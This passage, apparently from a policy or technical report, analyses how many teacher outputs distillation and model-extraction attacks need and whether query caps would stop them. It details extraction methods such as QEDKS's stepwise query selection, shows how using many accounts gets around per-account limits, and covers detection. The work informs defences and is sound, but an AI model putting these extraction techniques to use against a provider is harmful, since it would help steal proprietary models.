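Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 produced an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, produced 711 tokens of output. One query to a reasoning model can therefore yield over ten times as much training text. The content probably matters more than the length, because traces can teach general methods. A model that learns to check a solution by substituting it back into the equation can do this for every equation, whereas learning the capital of Tanzania does not help it with any other capital.

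DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning, without worked examples. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the company sampled 16 answers from a large base model, checked them by fixed rules, and adjusted the weights to make the better answers more probable. Training raised the score of this model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek trained R1 in a longer process that alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned open models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on 800,000 samples generated with R1, using no reinforcement learning.

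The table gives percentages on AIME, on MATH-500 (easier mathematics), on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and on LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
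| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and came within 10 points of it on every test. This is clearly ability and not style, since a confident tone can't raise the score on a competition problem with one correct number. The table doesn't include the students' scores before distillation, but Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study in which a small DeepSeek student rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples.

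DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B student needed a teacher by training Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science for over 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model, and also did worse on the other three tests. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation, at lower cost, but that progress beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled student benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already run on a model twenty times larger, so the two methods did not involve equal effort. This is what makes distillation attractive to an imitator, who can benefit from expensive training that somebody else has paid for.

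DeepSeek owned the teacher in these experiments, so it had the full reasoning traces, could generate as many as it liked and could choose which to keep. An outsider who queries a closed model often receives only summaries of the reasoning, and pays for each one. The scores therefore show what distillation can do with an ideal $P$ and no practical limit on $Q$. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that later reinforcement learning can make up for much of the missing reasoning, so an outsider may do nearly as well.

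### Facts, long tasks and the base model

All four tests in the table measure reasoning, the main focus of R1's own training. The results show that students can solve new problems of familiar kinds. It is less certain whether this ability extends to other kinds of work. Gudibande and colleagues' students improved only on tasks that their training data covered heavily.

The smallest student's results give some indication of what distillation does not transfer. Qwen 1.5B scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but 16 points lower on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, and about half as high on programming. A model of that size may have too little capacity for the knowledge involved. DeepSeek did not test the students on factual recall alone, so the experiments cannot separate missing knowledge from weak reasoning.

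It also did not test them on long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The shortfall may be larger there because errors accumulate. If a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and a student 95%, and one mistake ruins the task, the teacher completes 61% of 50-step tasks and the student 8%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the true difference may be much smaller. How much smaller depends on whether the student has also learned to recover from mistakes, which a dataset of successful runs with few mistakes would teach badly.

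The base model affected the outcome at least as much in 2025 as in 2023. Trained on the same 800,000 samples, Qwen 32B did slightly better on AIME than Llama 70B, which is more than twice its size, but Llama did better on GPQA. So the result depends on what the base model learned in pre-training as well as on its size, and an attacker with a poor base model cannot rely on more queries to fix it.

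An imitator may want only some of the teacher's skills, in which case partial copying is enough. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*, a Straits Times article on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models, though not a leading model's full capabilities.

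### How much do rival laboratories owe to distillation?

American companies and officials have accused several Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale. Informed people disagree about how much this contributed to the Chinese models.

Distillation may have contributed a great deal to Chinese models because it reduces the computing needed for reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times, American developers now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A distiller can instead train on the outputs of a model that has already been through this process. The saving matters more to Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips. Researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology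 & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

Other sources infer the effect of distillation from how well Chinese models perform. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports the view of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with far less computing power. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and architectures, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) on the forum LessWrong, lists smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments alongside distillation as American contributions. It calls the influence of distillation "plausibly significant",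 which seems about right for this kind of evidence. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions against the distillers, but their *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* describes the size of the transfer as "unclear and disputed".

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues instead that laboratories use distilled data mostly as a "cold start", to give a model some initial skill, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A teacher can't supply those attempts, because reinforcement learning works badly on another model's outputs. R1-Zero had already shown that a laboratory can skip the cold start.

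The method DeepSeek used makes it possible to see what a cold start is worth. The weight that each sampled answer receives in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. Suppose that only correctness earns a reward. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model has nothing to learn from. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. With $p = 0.1\%$ this is 1.6%, and with $p = 10\%$ it is 81%. Distilled examples that raise $p$ from the lower figure to the higher would make about fifty times as many questions useful.

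The dispute is therefore largely about how often a laboratory's model starts with a success rate near zero. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success, but says that getting it is rarely the main obstacle. It is harder to build varied training tasks and to check answers in ways the model cannot cheat, and a laboratory has to do both for itself. The laboratory can also sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. At a success rate of $p = 0.1\%$, this is possible but wasteful, because each success takes a thousand attempts on average.

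DeepSeek's figures support this view for a very large model and for mathematics. A few thousand cold-start examples brought a version of R1 to 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. R1-Zero, which had no cold start, reached 77.9%. The examples evidently saved a lot of early work without raising the level the model could reach. For the 32B model, however, distillation beat reinforcement learning by about 26 points.

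R1-Zero had some exposure to other models' outputs, however. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it denies that synthetic data was added on purpose. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first OpenAI reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. A model can evidently learn to reason without another model's traces, although this small model's score was still low.

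Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, takes a position between the two camps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026, estimates that the two largest campaigns collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion. He accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubts that it was a crucial factor, partly because outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. (By September, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages collected in five months, so an argument from the February volumes may understate the effect.)

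In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems on which American models are far ahead. This fits the arithmetic above, because $p$ is likely to be near zero on those questions. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have struggled to switch their training recipes to stronger teachers. If he is right, an attacker may need many failed trials before a collection of outputs becomes useful. This is a practitioner's judgement, not experimental evidence, and the people who make such judgements have interests of their own. Zyphra, for instance, distils other companies' models, and American laboratories gain if governments restrict their competitors.

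Sources also disagree about whether a laboratory can use distillation to surpass the teacher model. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly warned that the method may bring companies near the frontier but not beyond it, according to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*. Interconnects gives a counterexample from Anthropic, whose mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus, but he is inferring this from outside the company, and Anthropic had advantages that an attacker lacks.

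Settling how much distillation contributes would require training the same large base model with the same reinforcement learning, once with a rival's outputs and once without. Without that experiment, the two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories. Khan's estimate amounts to a setback of up to six months, which is also temporary, but a long time in this industry.

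The value of the data also depends on where else an imitator could get it. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run that teacher on their own machines without a rate limit. Lambert wrote in February that plenty of models could be used to distil mathematics, but that Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at agentic work. He expected that advantage to shrink within months. A query limit is therefore most useful to a provider soon after a release, on tasks where no freely available model is nearly as good.

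## How many teacher outputs are enough?

A cap on queries prevents distillation only if it is lower than the number of outputs the attacker needs. Researchers have trained good students on anything from several hundred outputs to more than a million. The number needed depends mainly on the model the attacker starts with and how closely the student has to match the teacher.

### A thousand reasoning traces

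The best-known small dataset comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025). It contains 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Fine-tuning on this dataset took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model, on the AIME 2024 maths exam from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% with "budget forcing", in which the software appends "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning. Gemini scored 60.0%.

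In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 57.1% with the same base model and 817 mathematics problems. The solutions came from human experts, official answer keys, R1 and other open models, so not all were teacher outputs. In a side experiment that is a purer case of distillation, training only on R1's answers to 500 past AIME problems brought the student to 51.5%. With 500 easy problems instead, the score was about 16 points lower.

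The table compares students built on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, with all scores given as percentages. The two rows with new traces come from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which compared different teachers on the s1 questions.

| Training data | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
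| LIMO | several sources | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| s1, with budget forcing | Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1 questions, new traces | R1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| s1 questions, new traces | Claude 3.7 | 1,000 | 40.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| All traces collected for s1 | Gemini | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

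Training on 1,000 traces from R1 worked as well as training on 800,000 for MATH-500 and GPQA, but on AIME, scores were 16 points higher with the larger dataset. A query cap is therefore more useful to a provider that wants to protect performance on the hardest problems than to one concerned about ordinary competition mathematics.

The AIME scores are rough, however. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and 16 points is about five problems. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that training on all 59,000 traces could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than training on the chosen 1,000. Papers also measure scores differently. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem and gave the untrained base model 16.5%, ten points lower than its score in the table.

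### Queries made and outputs kept

The figure of 1,000 is the number of examples used in training. To get them, Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini 59,029 questions and then discarded more than 98% of the results, so $Q$ in the threat model was about 59,000. At 8,000 tokens per trace and 1 million tokens a day, one new account would need 8 days to collect 1,000 traces and 472 days to collect 59,000.

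The selection clearly mattered. A thousand traces picked at random from the same collection gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the chosen thousand under the same conditions. But much of the selection did not depend on Gemini's answers. The researchers removed questions that two smaller or equal-sized Qwen models could solve, which an attacker can check without querying the teacher, and spread the rest over 50 subject areas. They needed Gemini's output mainly to favour questions with long traces. An attacker short of queries could do most of the selection first and then send the teacher far fewer than 59,000 questions.

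Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems. They dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within a few attempts, then ran R1 and other strong models repeatedly on the rest and kept the problems that these models seldom solved. This testing requires no API queries with an open model such as R1, but with a closed teacher it could take far more queries than the 817 examples in the final set.

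### Does the base model already have the ability?

Both groups propose that the base model gained its reasoning ability in pre-training and that fine-tuning only brings it out, as Gudibande and colleagues had proposed for knowledge. On this view, the traces merely teach the student to work at length and check its steps. Ye and colleagues call the amount of demonstration needed to bring out an ability the "elicitation threshold". They argue that it depends on how much the base model knows and how good the examples are, not on how hard the task is.

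The best evidence in "LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" is a comparison of two generations of Qwen. After training on the same 817 examples, the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 10.0% on AIME, while a newer model of the same size and architecture scored 57.1%. The newer model's pre-training data was better, particularly in mathematics and code. The quality of the examples also made a difference. For 500 problems, training on the best-organised solutions, which included frequent checks, gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on bare lists of steps.

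The s1 data suggest the same thing. Only 53.6% of its 1,000 solutions were correct, yet the student improved greatly. If it had been learning mathematical facts from Gemini, so many wrong answers should have done more damage. It seems more likely that it learned a way of working through problems. This also means an attacker need not use queries to replace wrong answers. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found no significant benefit over keeping them all.

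Some evidence suggests that "already has the ability" is too strong. Muennighoff and colleagues let the base model, before fine-tuning, answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still could not match the fine-tuned student.

Results from smaller students are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The 17,000 R1 traces that took a 32B model to 63.3% on AIME left a 7B model at 14.3%, slightly below its score of 15.0% before that training. Guha and colleagues brought the same 7B model to 69.0% with 1.2 million examples, so either the training supplied an ability the model had lacked, or the model already had the ability and 17,000 examples were not enough to elicit it.

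Ye and colleagues could answer that the 17,000 examples were of poorer quality, and the later dataset was made with a much better recipe. But that answer makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on a weak base model or poor examples. In practice, an attacker with a strong open model can gain a lot from a thousand good outputs, while one who wants a small, cheap student probably needs many more.

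### How the score grows with the data

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples, to find a good recipe, and then scaled up the best one. Their teacher was QwQ-32B, an open Alibaba reasoning model that produced better students than R1 despite scoring lower on several tests. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a plot starting at 316 examples, its average score rose with every stage of the recipe. It also rose with the amount of data, apart from some dips and jumps.

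Scores at two sizes give a rough idea of how quickly scores rise with size. The last column shows the average gain per doubling, which is the difference between the two scores divided by the 3.6 doublings from 100,000 to 1.2 million.

| Test | Untrained | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 4.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 3.4 |
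| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 problems | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 5.8 |

As an approximation, the score at $N$ examples is

$$S(N) \approx S(N_0) + b \log_2 \frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $N_0$ is a size at which the score is known and $b$ is the gain per doubling. Two points do not establish a law, and the curve must flatten eventually because no score exceeds 100%. It has already flattened on MATH-500. Guha and colleagues leave open what happens as a student approaches its teacher's level.

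The formula implies that a rate limit has only a weak effect on the student's quality. By the earlier formula for collection time, the number of outputs an attacker can collect by a deadline, $N$, is proportional to the daily allowance $r$. Halving $r$ therefore halves $N$ and lowers the student's score by $b$ points, about 4 on AIME 2024. To lower the score by 15 points, the provider would have to cut the limit to a twelfth of its value. The effect is smaller for a 32B student, where going from 1,000 to 800,000 R1 traces adds 16 points, or less than 2 per doubling.

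Tokens may be a better measure than examples. A sample of 12,000 complete traces averaged 11,600 tokens each. At that length, 1.2 million outputs come to about 14 billion tokens. Collecting them would cost $278,000 at $20 per million tokens and take 100 new accounts 139 days at 1 million tokens a day each. The attacker cannot easily save money or time by shortening the traces. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, the average length fell to 300 tokens and the student's scores dropped by a relative 49%.

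These experiments also bear on the difference between $Q$ and $D$. The final dataset contains 16 answers to each question, so its 1.2 million outputs come from only about 75,000 prompts. In tests on science questions with a fixed number of examples, training on a few questions with 16 answers each worked at least as well as training on many questions with one answer each. An attacker who is short of prompts can therefore compensate by sending each one more times. This slightly favours rate limits, because it makes $Q$, which they restrict, scarcer than $D$.

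### Six attacks at three budgets

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues seems at first to contradict all this, since students in it gained almost nothing from a hundred times as many queries. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both from Meta. The benchmark compares six ways of extracting a model:

- SeqKD is ordinary distillation with prompts from a fixed pool.
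- Model Leeching wraps prompts in templates and trains only on the answer it parses out of the teacher's text.
- QEDKS starts from a few seed questions, expands them with templates and asks follow-up questions about the teacher's answers.
- SODA continues from the SeqKD student. It pairs each teacher answer with one of the student's own and trains the student to prefer the teacher's.
- LoRD repeatedly samples two answers from the student and uses them with the teacher's answer for pairwise training.
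- GAD trains a second model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and uses its judgements to train the student.

Four fifths of the pool's 100,000 prompts were real users' messages to chatbots, and the rest came from public question sets. Liu and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. They measured fidelity by using BERTScore, a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match, to compare the wording of the student's and teacher's answers to 3,000 other prompts. They tested four of the attacks at all three budgets and the other two only at 1,000 queries.

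| Attack | Capability, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.3 | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| LoRD | not tested | 57.4 | not tested | not tested | 0.29 | not tested |
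| GAD | not tested | 55.8 | not tested | not tested | 0.15 | not tested |

Capability rose steadily with the query budget only for SODA, which gained half a point. It fell for two other attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a budget depends on how the attacker chooses prompts and trains on the answers, as well as on the number of queries.

The table does not establish how much the student gained from extraction at any query budget, because the student was already a finished chat model and the benchmark does not report its score before the attack. The gain may be close to zero, so the table is not evidence that 100 queries suffice to steal a model. With 100 answers in batches of 32, SeqKD adjusts the student's weights only three or four times. Four quite different attacks also produced nearly identical capability and fidelity at 100 queries, as one would expect if all four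 students were still much like the original Llama. Even the fidelity of 0.34 may reflect the fact that the student and teacher belong to the same model family.

Small differences in the table may also be noise. Another experiment, on rewriting the teacher's answers before training, included a SeqKD run with no defence or rewriting. It used the same two models and the same budget of 1,000, but the student scored 58.3, nearly three points lower than in the table.

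The fall in fidelity at 10,000 queries is too large to be noise. For SeqKD and SODA, it happened because the students began to repeat themselves. The share of repeated four-token sequences in SeqKD's answers rose from 12% to 46%. An attacker would notice the repetition and change the training settings, so a provider should not rely on it for protection. Model Leeching's student drifted away from the teacher's wording because it saw only the parsed answers.

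The benchmark also differs from s1 and OpenThoughts in what the student could learn. Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model, its answers stopped at 1,536 tokens, and five of the six tests were multiple-choice and did not require the student to write out any reasoning. This is close to the broad imitation that Gudibande and colleagues studied in 2023, where more data did not help either. The results therefore conflict less than they appear to, since more ordinary chat answers add little to a model that can already chat, while more reasoning traces improve a student on hard problems.

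The choice of attack made more difference in the experiments on defences, where the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the student was Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned. At 1,000 queries and with no defence, QEDKS reached a capability of 63.3 and SeqKD reached 57.6. Repeating the budget sweep with this pair, and reporting the student's score before training, would show much more clearly how many queries a copy needs.

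### When the student starts from nothing

All these students had already been through pre-training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) considers distillation as an alternative to pre-training. Its law estimates a student's performance from the available computing power and how that power is divided between teacher and student. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pre-training up to an amount of computation that grows predictably with the student's size. If the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pre-training is better.

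For an attacker, who already has a teacher, the law suggests that distillation stops being better than ordinary text at some point, and that this point comes later for a larger student. But the law does not give the number of API calls an attacker needs. It measures computation, which matters to a developer who runs the teacher, and it describes a student that must learn language and facts from scratch. The s1 student had already learned those from trillions of tokens before it was trained on Gemini's outputs.

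Rate limits would be a serious obstacle to pre-training on a rival's outputs. Matching LLaMA's trillion training tokens with teacher outputs would cost $20 million at $20 per million tokens. Collecting them would take almost three years with 1,000 new accounts, each receiving 1 million tokens a day.

### Where a cap would bind

The next table lists how many outputs particular projects used. These numbers were sufficient, but a more careful attacker might manage with fewer.

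| Goal | Outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, strong 32B base model | 500 to 1,000 | Ye and colleagues; Muennighoff and colleagues |
| One narrow question-answering task | 6,000 | Gudibande and colleagues |
| The style of a chat assistant | 52,000 to 70,000 | Taori and colleagues; LMSYS |
| Mathematics and science, 7B student | 100,000 | Guha and colleagues |
| Reasoning within 10 points of R1, 32B student | 800,000 | DeepSeek |
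| Harder mathematics and programming, 7B student | 1.2 million | Guha and colleagues |
| Broad ability for a rival laboratory | unknown; three laboratories collected over 16 million | Anthropic |
| Replacing pre-training | about 125 million traces of 8,000 tokens | a trillion tokens, as for LLaMA |

Suppose first that the provider could enforce a cap on the total number of outputs an attacker collects, over any length of time. A cap of 1,000 would block every goal except the one in the top row. It would also have blocked s1 as the researchers carried it out, but not an attacker who chose the 1,000 questions beforehand. The same cap would make the service useless to most businesses.

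A cap of 100,000 would leave many more customers unaffected, though not the largest. It would still allow the first four goals but restrict the rest. A 7B student trained on 100,000 examples would score about 15 points lower on AIME 2024 and 21 lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained on 1.2 million, but only 1 point lower on MATH-500. That loss would matter to somebody who wants a leading small model, but hardly at all to somebody who just wants a useful one.

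A cap of 10 million would affect only the last two goals. It might not restrict even a rival laboratory, because the 16 million exchanges in the table average just over 5 million per laboratory.

In practice, limits apply per account, so an attacker with 100 accounts could collect 100,000 outputs under a cap of 1,000 and 10 million under a cap of 100,000.

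## How can an attacker get by with fewer queries?

An attacker who cannot get 100 accounts may still be able to distil the model within a query cap if the student model learns more from each query, or if someone else has already collected suitable outputs.

### Active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant whose credit score exceeds a secret threshold between 0 and 1,000, and an attacker wants to locate the threshold to within one point. If she queries $n$ random scores, the answers narrow the threshold to a gap of about $2000/n$ points, so she needs around 2,000 queries. If she instead queries 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range, she needs only ten, because $2^{10} = 1024$.

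Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that stealing a model is nearly the same problem as active learning. The attacker is the learner, the API supplies the labels, and each label costs money. The attacker can even make up inputs that a human annotator couldn't make sense of, since the API will label them anyway. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$ if they are chosen at random, but as $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ with active learning, under suitable assumptions about the data.

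In their experiments, an attacker who saw only the predicted labels needed 900 queries, costing $0.09, to copy a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs almost exactly. When the server gave a wrong label 40% of the time, the attack took 36,546 queries, which still cost only $3.65. Noise tailored to each query defeated the active attack, but an ordinary learning algorithm could still copy the model.

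Savings on this scale depend on each answer ruling out a large share of the remaining possibilities, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small networks return zero almost everywhere, so an attacker learns almost nothing until a query happens to land in a tiny region. With 8-bit inputs, finding that region in a network with 30 hidden neurons could take on the order of $10^{24}$ queries.

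One attack recovers some small networks almost exactly. It works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. As the input moves along a line, the output of such a network follows straight segments. The slope changes where a neuron switches on or off, and the size of the change reveals that neuron's weights up to their sign. Further steps determine the signs and the output layer. The attack needs the network's raw scores at high numerical precision, which language-model APIs don't normally return.

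Training a student on the teacher's answers is less exact. In a test on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the teacher's complete training set, but the students agreed with the teacher on only about 93.4% of test pictures. Random choices during training caused the remaining disagreement, so there was no reason to expect more queries to close the gap.

Their largest saving came from training on unlabelled data with the MixMatch method. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries, while ordinary training on the teacher's answers reached 86.5% with 4,000. The attacker had tens of thousands of relevant pictures that he never sent to the teacher, so in the threat model's terms, he made up for a small $Q$ with a large $D$.

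*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that results like these mostly reflect the data the attacker already has. If extraction took as few queries as some papers report, active learning researchers should need similarly few labels on ordinary tasks, and they generally don't. The objection fits the MixMatch experiment well, since the attacker had the teacher's whole training set except the labels. Someone distilling a language model rarely has the teacher's training data, but starting from a strong open base model similarly reduces the queries needed, as the small datasets of s1 and LIMO suggest.

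### QEDKS

QEDKS, one of the six attacks in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, applies active learning to language models. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, designed it for an attacker who knows nothing about the teacher's special field and has no prompts for it. It works roughly as follows:

1. A few general prompts lead the teacher to name important terms in its field. For each term, the attacker's program writes four questions, which ask for its definition, its types, its function and what it is part of.
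2. The student answers the waiting questions on the attacker's own machine, and the program sends the teacher the one on which the student seems least certain.
3. If the two answers differ a lot, the program asks the teacher to explain the student's error.
4. If the teacher's answer covers several topics, the program asks a follow-up question about each.
5. Every so often, the program turns to a topic it has neglected.

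The measure of uncertainty is perplexity. For a student's answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$,

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the student was on average about as unsure as if it had been choosing between five equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but selecting questions by perplexity would miss those that the student answers confidently but wrongly.

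Li and colleagues gave each method 500 queries to an OpenAI model listed as ChatGPT-4.1. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a student based on Llama-3.1 8B. Model Leeching used simple exam-style questions, and EvoKD ordered the same questions by the student's uncertainty.

| Test | Student before | Model Leeching | EvoKD | QEDKS | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 |
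| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 55.3 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 24.7 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| FOMC (monetary policy) | 41.0 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| HeadLine (financial headlines) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| FPB (sentiment in financial reports) | 65.9 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

QEDKS closed between two fifths and four fifths of the gap between the student and the teacher, but most of that gain was possible without clever query selection. Averaged over the six tests, Model Leeching's plain questions raised the student's score by 9.7 points, compared with 12.0 for QEDKS.

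The saving in queries is clearest on MedQA, where QEDKS scored 59.5% after 150 queries, more than Model Leeching scored after 500. Li and colleagues say that QEDKS also beat EvoKD's final score, but they report 60.5% for EvoKD. On HeadLine, QEDKS reached about 84% after 250 queries, while the other two methods levelled off around 81%. QEDKS therefore needed perhaps a third to a half as many queries as Model Leeching on these tests. The true saving may be smaller, because the published algorithm counts rounds, not queries, and a round can include a second query for the correction.

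It is also unclear how much the uncertainty measure contributes. When Li and colleagues removed the feedback-guided part of the method, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MedQA but by only 0.1 on FOMC. They acknowledge that their tests are mostly classification tasks, which provide little evidence about long answers or broader reasoning.

The later benchmark, which shares an author with the QEDKS paper, tested only QEDKS's templates and follow-up questions, without its perplexity-based selection. With 1,000 queries, this version did worse than ordinary distillation on the Llama pair of models and better on the Qwen pair. The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of prompts, because Liu and colleagues also trained the QEDKS student at ten times the learning rate and went through its data twice instead of once. These differences could explain part of its advantage on the Qwen pair.

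Generated questions also make an attack easier to detect, because they look unusual. Liu and colleagues divided each attack's queries into 20 batches of 50 and ran three detectors on them. Two of the detectors flagged every QEDKS batch, but together they flagged only one batch from ordinary distillation, whose prompts came mostly from real users. They raised no false alarms, but the test included only four harmless batches, so this is weak evidence of a low false positive rate.

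The reduction from 500 queries to 150 hardly matters to a provider that relies on rate limits, since any usable cap would allow either number. It would matter if the same proportional reduction applied to the million or so outputs used to train the best small reasoning models, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Labels, answers and traces

An attacker can also try to learn more from each query. If the teacher only picks one of four options, its reply carries at most two bits of information. A full answer of a few hundred tokens also shows the student how to reach the result. A reasoning trace may run to 8,000 tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections. The OpenThoughts experiments showed that these are worth copying.

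A request limit counts all these replies equally. Anthropic's token limit for Opus 5.5 holds a Start customer to 50 such traces a minute. A request limit would have to be set at 50 requests a minute to do the same, which would also severely restrict a company that sorts support tickets with one-word replies. Token limits therefore work better against distillation, because they roughly follow the amount of training text a customer receives.

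### Why providers withhold probabilities

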